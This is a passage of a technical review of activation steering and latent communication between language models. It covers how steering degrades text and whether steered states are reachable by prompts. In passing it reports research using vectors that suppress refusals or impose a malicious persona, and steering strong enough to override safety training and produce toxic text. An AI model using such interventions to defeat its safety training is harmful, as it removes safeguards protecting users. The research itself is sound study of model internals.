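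### A message in the right form with the wrong content

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested unusable messages separately from well-formed but wrong ones in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, during which it can revise the whole answer. In these experiments, a trained encoder compresses the sender's hidden states into four short vectors, and a second trained module converts them into a form the receiver can use.

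The smaller model, Tiny-A2D, had to follow a chain of two to four facts divided between two agents. The receiver answered correctly in 8.6 per cent of cases without a message, 72.9 per cent with the matching message and 9.3 per cent with a message from another example. Vectors of zeros and random vectors with the same average and spread as real messages also left accuracy near chance.

The wrong message helps accuracy no more than the random one, but it affects the receiver differently. When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts, so that the message was well formed but led to a different answer, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of cases. It gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 per cent of cases, the same rate at which it had used true messages correctly. A wrong message can therefore lead this receiver to a specific wrong answer even when the message's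 form is not unusual.

In the larger Dream-7B, such a message can be worse than no message. The model answered science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of the two facts needed. Accuracy was 72.6 per cent without messages, 80.8 per cent with matching messages and 46.8 per cent with messages from other questions. The vectors entered Dream as extra input embeddings, and Gazzaev and colleagues scaled them to the usual length, so a difference in vector length can't explain the drop.

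The encoder's training may explain part of this result. The encoder learned to preserve the correct option's label, and the researchers took each wrong message from a question whose correct option had a different label, so the message may have pointed to the wrong option. The paper gives no accuracy for random vectors in this task, so we don't know how a badly formed message would affect accuracy.

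The number of exchanges also mattered. A single exchange just before the answer reached 87.8 per cent, 7 percentage points more than four exchanges along the way. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that repeated messages interfere with each agent's work on its own fact. But in a task where one agent had to request a code from the other, two well-timed exchanges reached 100 per cent, while a single late one reached 10.8 per cent.

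Other researchers have applied the same kind of test to models that write one token at a time. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) keeps a fixed set of key-value caches and changes only which question receives which cache. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports that similar overall scores can hide opposing effects, such as harm from the presence of a message and benefit from its content.

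### Feeding back a mixture of embeddings

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to never feed a final state back. In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the sender turns its final state into token probabilities as usual, then takes an average of the most probable tokens' embeddings as its next input. In the two-token example, probabilities of 73 per cent for "Oslo" and 27 per cent for "Rome" give the mixture (0.73, 0.27), which favours the token the model predicts. J-Comm also shifts weight towards probable tokens whose embeddings resemble those of other probable tokens, which raises the share of "Oslo" to 81 per cent here.

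The receiver gets the same mixtures, built from its own embeddings and scaled to their average length. A second message lists 32 tokens that describe the sender's state at an intermediate layer. The receiver reconstructs a vector from this list and adds it to its own state at that depth.

Wang and colleagues derive an exact formula for how this addition changes every logit, but they report no measurements of how the next-token distribution changes. Their experiments compare accuracy and the number of tokens. With two copies of Qwen3-4B, J-Comm solved 92.0 per cent of MATH500 problems, StateBridge 89.4 and LatentMAS 83.2. Qwen3-4B without any message solved 88.2 per cent in the paper's main experiment. If the two experiments are comparable, the messages from LatentMAS lowered accuracy on this benchmark.

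In one printed case, the receiver had to find the number of ways to seat eight people around a square table. With both messages, it solved the problem in 6,018 tokens. When the second message was removed or replaced with one from another question, it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without giving an answer. Both unfinished outputs include the correct formula and a wrong one, so the receiver seems to have failed to settle on one rather than produced nonsense. Wang and colleagues count unfinished answers as wrong, so their accuracy figures do not show how often this happened.

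## Repetition and broken text under strong steering

Experiments that pass states between models mostly report scores rather than showing the broken output. When steering a single model, a researcher can raise the strength step by step and read the text at each setting. Braun and colleagues did this for summaries of messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability with separate vectors, mostly at strengths from −5 to 5. Negative strengths push away from the property, and a strength of 1 adds the full difference between the average states of the contrasting examples.

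### Invented facts, then loops

The summaries broke down in two stages, and in the first the models invented facts that suited the steered property. For an article about the airline Finnair, the unsteered Llama-3.2-1B wrote that people had criticised the company on social media and that it had withdrawn a claim about not flying over Ukraine. At a strength of 1.5 towards positive sentiment, the model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". In the same summary, it described two different things as a great relief for passengers, an early sign of the repetition that follows at higher strengths.

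To measure the first stage, Braun and colleagues checked 25 news summaries per setting against their sources. For Llama-3.2-1B, they found 4 contradictions in the unsteered summaries, 10 at a sentiment strength of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. They conclude that steering for content, such as sentiment, causes more invention than steering for style, such as readability. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the readability vector also produced 7 and 5 contradictions in the smaller model.

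In the second stage, the models repeated words. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B strongly towards toxicity, one of its summaries was a single swear word, repeated over and over. They describe the repeated words as strongly associated with the steering direction. That description fits the swear word but not every case. When they steered the same model away from toxicity, it filled one summary with the word "and", and another with phrases such as "the positive and the supportive".

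The paper shows perplexity only as curves, but it gives numerical values for Distinct-2 and for a judge model's scores, which are between 0 and 1, in one series of 250 summaries per strength. The series apparently comes from the readability vector, since the text gets simpler as the strength rises.

| Strength | Distinct-2 | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
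| −2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Braun and colleagues place the serious damage beyond a strength of 2, but here fluency has already fallen by more than half at 2. Fluency also falls sooner than faithfulness, reversing the order of the two stages. The order may therefore depend on the property being steered, with invention appearing first for sentiment and clumsy or repetitive wording first for readability. A small drop in Distinct-2 does not by itself indicate damage. At a strength of 0.5, Distinct-2 was 0.88 although fluency was 0.99, probably because simple writing reuses more words.

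Toxicity was the hardest property to steer. In Llama-3.1-8B, text quality fell sharply beyond a steering strength of 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2, when the summaries were already breaking down. Braun and colleagues attribute this difficulty to safety training. Adding a prompt that asked for toxic language made Llama-3.2-3B much more toxic at moderate strengths, without a complete breakdown. The repetition therefore seems to come from the strength needed to overcome safety training, not from toxic content itself.

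### Why a strong vector drowns out the context

Normalisation explains part of this collapse. The effect is easiest to calculate when a researcher adds λv just before the final normalisation. If the hidden state h and the vector v are at right angles and equally long, the cosine similarity between the sum and v is

cos(h + λv, v) = λ / √(1 + λ²)

If h and v are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between h + λv and v is 0.71 at λ = 1, 0.89 at λ = 2 and 0.98 at λ = 5. Because normalisation fixes the total length, the part from h shrinks to 1/√(1 + λ²) of its former size, or 20 per cent at λ = 5. The differences between logits that come from the context shrink by the same factor. Suppose the Colosseum prompt gives "Rome" a lead of 5 logits over "Oslo", or odds of 148 to 1, and v changes both logits equally. At λ = 5, the lead falls to 0.98 logits, or odds of 2.7 to 1.

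As λ grows further, the next-token distribution comes to depend on v alone, so it is the same for every prompt and at every position. Greedy decoding then repeats one token indefinitely, while sampling produces a jumble of the few words that v favours. The model must still be using the context to produce the loop in Macocco and colleagues, "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", because it puts "are" after "you" and "a" after "are". Loops of whole phrases must therefore arise at strengths where the distribution still depends partly on the context.

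Researchers usually add the vector much earlier, which leaves many layers to respond to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

logits = LN(h + λv + R(λ))Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalisation, W is the unembedding matrix and R(λ) is everything the later layers contribute. The term λv stays in the residual stream all the way to the end. Each later block works on a normalised copy of the stream, so there is a limit to the size of its output, however large λ becomes. At a high enough strength, λv therefore outweighs everything else, and the logits approach LN(v)Wᵀ for positive steering and LN(−v)Wᵀ for negative steering.

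R(λ) matters a great deal at moderate strengths. If the later layers add a vector four times as long as h and at right angles to both h and v, the final state has a cosine similarity to v of only 0.24 at λ = 1 and 0.77 at λ = 5. The context can still be lost, because the first block after the intervention receives a state with a similarity of 0.98 to v at λ = 5. Its output will then depend little on the prompt. That block may also never have received such a vector in training, so its output could be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to the property the researcher wanted. Steering every position also makes the states at different positions more similar, so attention has less information to distinguish them.

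Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models. Steering towards joy at a strength of 200 put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most probable next tokens, and steering towards mathematics at the same strength put "algebra" and "Pythagorean" there. In some cases, the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the output was broken and contained no words related to the concept. The summary full of "and" might have a similar cause, since the token a vector makes most probable need not be meaningful.

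The vocabulary also narrows before this limit. As the strength rises, most words related to the concept first gain probability and then lose it, while a few keep gaining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and observed the same pattern in real ones. Many related words therefore remain available over a range of strengths, but beyond that range the model has to reuse a handful.

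### How generated words keep a loop going

A language model tends to continue a repetition already in its context, and steering can produce the first few copies. Suppose a concept word normally has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the steering vector raises its logit by 5, which increases the probability to 13 per cent. The word soon appears in the text. If a few copies in the context raise the logit by another 3, the probability rises to 75 per cent, even though the steering strength has not changed.

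*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes a loop's chance of surviving as the product of the chances of continuing it at each step. If each token of the loop has a probability of 0.99, the loop lasts for 100 tokens 37 per cent of the time. If each has a probability of 0.999, it lasts that long 90 per cent of the time.

The sampling method can make it impossible for the model to leave a loop. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, a loop token with a probability of 0.96 is the only one left. Macocco and colleagues used p = 0.6 and no repetition penalty, so any token with a probability of at least 0.6 was certain to be chosen. The sampling may therefore have contributed as much as the steering to some of their "carrot" loops.

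Unsteered models can also produce loops of this kind. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on a prompt that was already repetitive. With top-p sampling, the models kept repeating in 27 to 61 per cent of cases. For GPT-2 Large, the rate was 47 per cent with top-p sampling and 23 per cent with a rule that discards only tokens below a fixed probability.

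Steering makes it harder for a model to leave such a loop permanently. When an unsteered model happens to choose a different word, the changed context may lead it to different text, but in a steered model the vector raises the probability of the same words again at the next step. A repetition penalty works against this, but *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* points out that if the penalty has an upper limit, the loop continues when its lead over other tokens is larger than that limit.

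### Early stops, foreign words and other failures

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at ICML 2026, divides the failures of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct under steering into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, in which the answer is cut short. It covers seven alignment-relevant behaviours and defines a numerical criterion for each type of collapse. A vector that happens to favour the end-of-text token would cause truncation, since the normalisation argument applies to that token as to any other.

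The collapse in that study is abrupt, whereas the fluency scores reported by Braun and colleagues fall gradually. The two findings are compatible, because averaging over many texts can turn sudden failures into a smooth curve. For example, the mean fluency of 0.69 at strength 1.5 would result if 59 per cent of the summaries were as fluent as unsteered ones and the rest were as poor as those at strength 5.

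How easily the model collapses also depends on the behaviour and the direction of steering, so no single strength is safe for all vectors. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where coherence fell earlier and more steeply when researchers amplified a personality trait than when they suppressed it. This may be partly because the experiments also used system prompts that asked for the trait. Suppressing a prompted trait moves the model back towards ordinary answers, while amplifying it moves the model further away. The readability series shows no such asymmetry, with fluency of 0.38 at −2 and 0.45 at 2.

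In the generation-collapse study, steering only the early tokens of a response reduced collapses and kept the intended effect. This fits the explanation based on feedback through generated text. Once the opening has the desired tone, the model can continue it from the context without further steering.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found another kind of failure, in which the text becomes unpredictable instead of repetitive. Jeong steered nine models towards emotions such as calm and desperation, and scored the text with an external language model. Jeong set the steering strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length and added the vector at every layer, so small strengths add up. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, adding 5 per cent at each layer comes to 1.4 times the state's length if that length stays constant. The table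 gives five of the nine models.

| Model | Perplexity at strength 0.005 | Perplexity at strength 0.05 | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent |

Low perplexity can be a sign of loops, as Jeong notes for the Gemma-3 models, whose output included "contentment contentment". But the Gemma-2 base model has an even lower perplexity at the high strength, and Jeong counts its output as coherent. The numbers alone don't justify classifying them differently. Jeong also attributes the type of failure to a model's architecture and not its size, but the experiment includes at most one size from each generation of models, so it can't separate the effects of architecture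 and size.

In the Qwen2.5 models, steering strengths of 0.03 and above produced Chinese words in answers to English prompts. Steering towards desperation produced a word for "searched", hostility a word for "invade", and happiness a phrase meaning "finally arrived", none of which translates the emotion's name. Gemma-3 1B produced emoji when Jeong steered it towards happiness, and the invented word "hostous" when he steered it away from calm. These are clear examples of out-of-distribution token behaviour, but they are few, and Jeong doesn't report how often such tokens appeared.

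### How much steering a model can take

Steering can damage a model's output even when the text is not obviously broken. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested for this at a steering strength of 1 in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They had the unsteered Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions, then measured how well the steered model predicted those answers. Perplexity worsened on almost all topics. On a second set of questions, written by another model, they found no detectable improvement from any vector.

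This test uses teacher forcing and, as Hao and colleagues note, approximates the KL divergence from the original model to the steered one. It therefore shows that the model's usual wording became less likely, but not that the steered model's own text would read badly. In their separate trial with Gemma 2 2B, steering towards French improved perplexity most on a French text and worsened it most on a Dutch one.

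Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simplified model that already predicts its training data perfectly, any small amount of steering raises the average surprisal, roughly in proportion to the square of the strength. They found the same rise in real models on a million tokens of web text, followed by a plateau at high strengths. This plateau is expected from the normalisation argument, because once predictions no longer depend on the context, more steering can't make them depend on it any less. The readability series also levels off, with distinct-2 falling by 0.31 between strengths 1 and 2 but only by 0.09 between 2 and 5.

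The steered property can also weaken as the text breaks down. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that judges' scores for a trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell steadily towards zero. Braun and colleagues also found that topic scores dropped at a strength of 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the concept mostly became more common and then stayed common. Their judge model only checked whether the concept was present, so a list of joyful words can pass without being a joyful answer.

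Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their quality at strengths that ruined smaller ones, and suggest that the extra layers absorb the disturbance. Hao and colleagues likewise report that Llama 3 70B stayed coherent at strengths that made the 8B version incoherent. The intended behaviour in multiple-choice answers kept increasing up to a strength of about 6 in the larger model but only 2 in the smaller one. They describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller model's.

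The curve could also be stretched because the vector is shorter relative to the larger model's hidden states. Hao and colleagues leave the ratio of these lengths to future work, so both explanations remain possible. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, however, steering hurt the larger model more. At a strength of 2, with vectors from 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7 per cent and the 70B model's fell by 8.4 per cent. Vectors from a single example did far more harm, with losses of 30.7 and 60.0 per cent. Averaging over many examples removes accidental differences from the vector, so part of the damage from steering may come from unintended content.

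Large models can also collapse under strong steering. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-27B with vectors added in its first sixteen layers. At a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 answers passed a coherence check, and at a strength of 5, only 4 did. The failures included repeated markers and nearly empty answers.

Post-training also seems to matter. Macocco and colleagues compared three steering methods on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used 60 concepts, such as carrots, and 1,000 continuations for each combination. In the base models, every method that introduced the concept made the text markedly less fluent, and contrastive activation addition offered the best balance between introducing the concept and keeping the text fluent. In the instruction-tuned models, fluency stayed near its maximum, but the concept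 appeared hardly more often than without steering.

Instruction-tuned models can break too. The model in the generation-collapse study was instruction-tuned, and so were both models in Hao and colleagues, which produced gibberish beyond a strength of 10 in either direction. Macocco and colleagues found instruction-tuned models resistant, but this may mean only that these models need a higher strength before anything happens. Their version of contrastive activation addition changed the outputs of attention blocks and not the residual stream directly, so its strength is hard to compare with the others.

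Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts with less damage than steering did. For removing toxic language, however, the steering methods worked better than either.

### Returning to the subject while still steered

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes breaks off, says it has made a mistake and returns to the question while the vector is still active, so a steered response does not always get worse as it goes on. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated concept. They set the strength for each concept so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. The scores tended to be either high or very low, which again suggests that steered text fails suddenly.

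In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

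Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and the three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) restarted in at most 1.2 per cent and improved in less than 1 per cent. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so the behaviour is a reaction to steering. The source of the vector made little difference. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6 per cent of cases when the vectors came from Wikipedia articles instead of a sparse autoencoder.

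These rates count only explicit restarts, so they miss any response that drifts back to the subject without comment. The comparison between models is also uneven. McKenzie and colleagues steered the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, about 41 per cent of the way through its layers and the others between 48 and 62 per cent, so the 70B model had a larger share of its layers left to respond to the vector. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

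Models recovered only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Recovery peaked slightly below the strength that gave a score of 30, and stronger steering ended in repetition. McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 throughout, so the text might have started looping sooner without it. An instruction in the prompt to stop and return to the subject raised the larger Llama model's rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent.

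Further tests separated the effect of the vector from the effect of the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95 per cent of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the vector makes restarts rarer and less successful.

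On-topic text can also help a steered model stay on topic. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening and 30.4 after an on-topic opening written by the unsteered model. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that recent on-topic text explains about half of this improvement over having no opening. They leave open whether the rest comes from the model's own corrections being more helpful context, from processes inside the model, or from both. Some of it may also reflect selection, because the corrections came from 447 episodes in which the model had already recovered, while the other continuations were fresh attempts.

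## Steered and patched states that ordinary text does not produce

A steering vector and a prompt can both make a model write cheerfully, but they may do so through different hidden states. If some prompt produces the same state as the steering vector, a steering experiment shows something the model can also do in ordinary use. Otherwise, the experiment may show only what happens when someone changes the hidden state directly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state exactly.

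### The proof

The proof concerns the map from each prompt to the hidden state it produces at a given layer. This map is surjective if it reaches every possible hidden state. Prompts are countable, meaning they could be listed one after another, and their number is finite if their length is limited. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts, but even these reach only scattered points in a continuous space. The map therefore can't be surjective. It is harder to show that steering doesn't happen to land on one of those points.

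Adding a random vector to a hidden state almost surely produces a state that ordinary text cannot reach. Only finitely many vectors lead from a given state to a reachable one, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. "Almost surely" means with probability one, even though exceptions are possible.

Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own states, so the vectors aren't random. For this case, the proof treats the model's initial weights as random and relies on the transformer being real-analytic in its weights. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series, a sum of powers, around every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are functions built from them by adding, multiplying or nesting. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that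 a transformer's hidden states are also real-analytic in its weights if the model uses activation functions such as GELU. ReLU does not qualify because it has a corner at zero.

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, a curve with no area, so a random point in the plane has probability zero of lying on it. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the states of two different prompts, s and s′, as a function of the weights Θ:

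h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

To show that h is not zero everywhere, the proof needs only one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different states. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off every layer works, because each final state is then just the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same state with probability zero. Gradient descent preserves this result, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with zero volume.

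von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, writes out the step from one pair of prompts to all pairs. There are finitely many pairs, and finitely many sets without volume have no volume together. The map from prompts to states is then injective, which means that no two prompts share a state.

Mishra and colleagues add the steering vector to the same kind of function:

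g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v(Θ))‖²

Here r is a state in the steered run just before v is added, and r′ is a state from a different prompt. The vector v is a difference between averages of hidden states, so it is also real-analytic, and again one setting of the weights with g above zero is enough. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for each way two prompts can differ.

Their construction needs at least two prompts in each group that defines the vector. With one prompt per group, v is r′ − r, and adding it to r gives r′. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, so it can reach a natural state if a researcher applies the vector at full strength to the prompt that produced r.

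The proof also assumes that the prompts in a group never all have the same token at the same position. Chat prompts violate this assumption because they all start with the same marker tokens, so the proof as written does not cover the chat models in the paper's own experiments. The conclusion probably still holds for them, since the coincidences that the assumption excludes are much more contrived than a shared opening marker.

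A researcher could also design a vector that makes the steered state equal another prompt's state at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the states at the next position then almost surely differ.

All these results assume unlimited numerical precision, but computers round numbers, so there can be more possible prompts than states. A state with 2,048 entries of 16 bits each can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more 2,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a state. Counting alone therefore cannot rule out that a very long prompt reaches a given steered state.

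Von Strauss acknowledges that models with rounded numbers do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. He therefore searched 100,000 texts for any that shared a hidden state. None did at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding hidden states to 4 bits produced a few shared states, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, which leaves the hidden states at higher precision. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues excludes quantised models, whose numbers are rounded in this way, but one such model behaved like the others in their experiments.

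### Trying to turn a steered state back into a prompt

If every prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that does this using the states at all the prompt's positions. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". SipIt compares the first observed state with the states that "a", "b" and "c" produce at that position, and finds that "a" matches. It then compares the second observed state with the second-position states for "a a", "a b" and "a c". SipIt tries each token in the vocabulary at most once per position.

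Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, all instruction-tuned. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models, but failed at the first token for every model and prompt when given steered states.

The researchers then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. In most cases these tokens reproduced the original prompt exactly, and in the others they differed from it at only a few positions, such as a marker at the end. When the models were given the reconstructed prompt without steering, they answered as usual.

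The original prompt remained nearest or almost nearest even at high steering strengths, which may seem surprising. Steering at one layer moves a state from r to r + λv. If r′ is the state that another token would have produced, r remains the nearer of the two as long as

2λ v·(r′ − r) < ‖r′ − r‖²

If v is at right angles to r′ − r, the left side is zero, so the original token stays nearest however large λ becomes. The result therefore shows that these vectors do not point strongly from one token's state towards another's, but the shift may still be large. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still returns the right prompt if each state has moved by less than half the smallest gap between the candidates, but their guarantee does not cover larger shifts.

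The failures to find an exact match add little to the theorem. Adding λv to a prompt's state changes that state, so at the first position the steered state could match only the states produced by the other tokens in the vocabulary, one per token. SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so the test never compared the steered states with those from the middle of a longer prompt, a case the theorem covers.

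### What the theorem leaves open

The hidden states that text can produce are isolated points, so even a tiny change to one produces a state that text can't. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.129 apart. Adding a steering vector a thousandth of that length would almost surely produce a state that no text can, but the model would probably still write the same text.

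The theorem therefore applies equally to negligible and ruinous shifts. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, steering Llama and Gemma with the persona vector gave usable answers at a strength of 1 and "garbage" at 2, although the steered states are unreachable at both strengths. Unreachability therefore can't explain the odd tokens or loops that appear under strong steering. Explaining them would require knowing how far the steered states lie from natural ones and in which directions, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

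The paper rightly warns researchers not to take successful steering as evidence that a prompt could achieve the same thing, but in places it also states that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. Even if no prompt produces the steered hidden states, one could still produce the behaviour, because different hidden states can lead to the same tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports that text added to a prompt made models answer in German almost as reliably as a steering vector did, although the distance between the prompted and steered states fell at first and then levelled off.

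Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show how an altered state can have the same effect on an attention head as extra text. The head's output is a weighted average of the values of the tokens in the context. Suppose a token already in the prompt has a weight of 3 and an additional token would have a weight of 1. A researcher can produce exactly the same average without adding the token by steering the existing one so that its weight becomes 4 and its value becomes three parts its original value and one part the additional token's.

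Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector can match a longer prompt's effect within a single layer if some direction in the hidden state changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. A state that no prompt produces can then pass on exactly what the longer prompt would have. The result holds the rest of the context fixed, and the same vector may no longer give an exact match when the state of the token that receives the head's output changes. Zhu and Zhu do not show that steering can imitate a prompt throughout a whole model.

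Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much an instruction shifts a model's hidden states at each token. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction, for example to flatter the user, and ran them through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two sets of states is the shift the instruction caused. In Llama-3.2-3B, this shift was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and they saw similar patterns in other models and for other properties.

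Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. If its strength suits the average token, it moves many states further than a prompt would and others not far enough. This is a more specific reason than the theorem gives for calling steered states unusual, but Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison does not link moving a token's state too far to strange output at that token.

### Mixing two natural states

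Grant and colleagues use a looser definition of a natural state. They count the whole region that natural states occupy, so a small shift can stay inside it. Their proof that patching can leave this region starts with a circle of radius r, filled with natural states. Measured from the centre, one natural state is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which lies at a distance of

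√(r² + r²) = r√2

from the centre, about 41 per cent beyond the edge.

The general proof builds a state by swapping in one coordinate at a time from other states in the region. If every swap stays inside the region, so does every combination of coordinate values found there. Among convex regions, which have no dents or gaps, this holds only for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so in any other convex region some swap produces a state outside it.

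The proof doesn't show how often this happens. If natural states are spread evenly over the circle and a researcher picks two at random, the mixed state falls outside only about 9 per cent of the time. Hidden states in a real model have thousands of dimensions and an unknown shape, so the frequency there has to be measured.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three intervention methods move a language model's hidden states from those that ordinary text produces. In mean-difference patching, they added a steering vector to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. With a sparse autoencoder, they replaced states of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new coordinates for the hidden state, in which one group of coordinates might encode a country and another a year. The researcher swaps one group between two prompts and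 converts the result back to the original coordinates.

They compared altered and natural states using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. If the natural states are at 0 and 2 on a line and the altered ones are at 1 and 3, the least movement is 1 per point, so the distance is 1. Because the measure compares whole sets rather than individual states, an intervention that swapped the states at 0 and 2 would have a distance of zero, even though each state had moved by 2.

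Two samples of natural states differ by chance, so Grant and colleagues computed the distance between such samples as a baseline. All three methods produced states whose distance from natural states exceeded this baseline. These results don't support a ranking of the methods, because the experiments used different layers and sample sizes, and DAS ran on a different model. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

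### Changes that later layers ignore

Whether a divergent state matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. Grant and colleagues regard a divergence as harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that do not alter the output of the later layers for any of the states under study.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries that usually rise together, and the later layers use only the sign of the second. One prompt gives (9, 8) and another gives (1, 2). Patching the 2 into the first state gives (9, 2), which no prompt produces. The output stays the same because 8 and 2 are both positive. The patch is therefore a fair test of the claim that the second entry acts through its sign.

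The same kind of change can invalidate a more detailed claim, such as one about how much each entry contributes to a sum. If a layer adds two entries together, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes their contributions but doesn't affect the sum or any conclusion about it.

### Hidden pathways and delayed effects

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural states but affects the output after the intervention. In their toy network, the steering vector changed the answer for one B state to "A" through such a pathway. The experiment supports the claim that the vector can produce this answer, but not that the network normally recognises class A in this way.

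To test whether the divergence had caused the answer "A", they moved the altered state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) to the nearest point between the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score fell to exactly 0 and the network no longer answered "A", which they take as confirmation. The correction switched off the hidden pathway, but the new point is not a natural state either. It is the average of the two natural A states, and the network does not answer "A" even for that average.

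Patching can also mislead when two parts of a state normally cancel out. Suppose a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ equals h₂ in every natural state. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the latter into the former gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is also −1. The entry h₂ seems to carry the decision, although in natural states h₃ and h₄ alone determine it. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

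An altered state can also give the expected answer in every test and a different one elsewhere, which they call a dormant behavioural change. Their example adds a third class, C, and a context value, c, to the toy network. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the outputs of its three units, the scores for the classes are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

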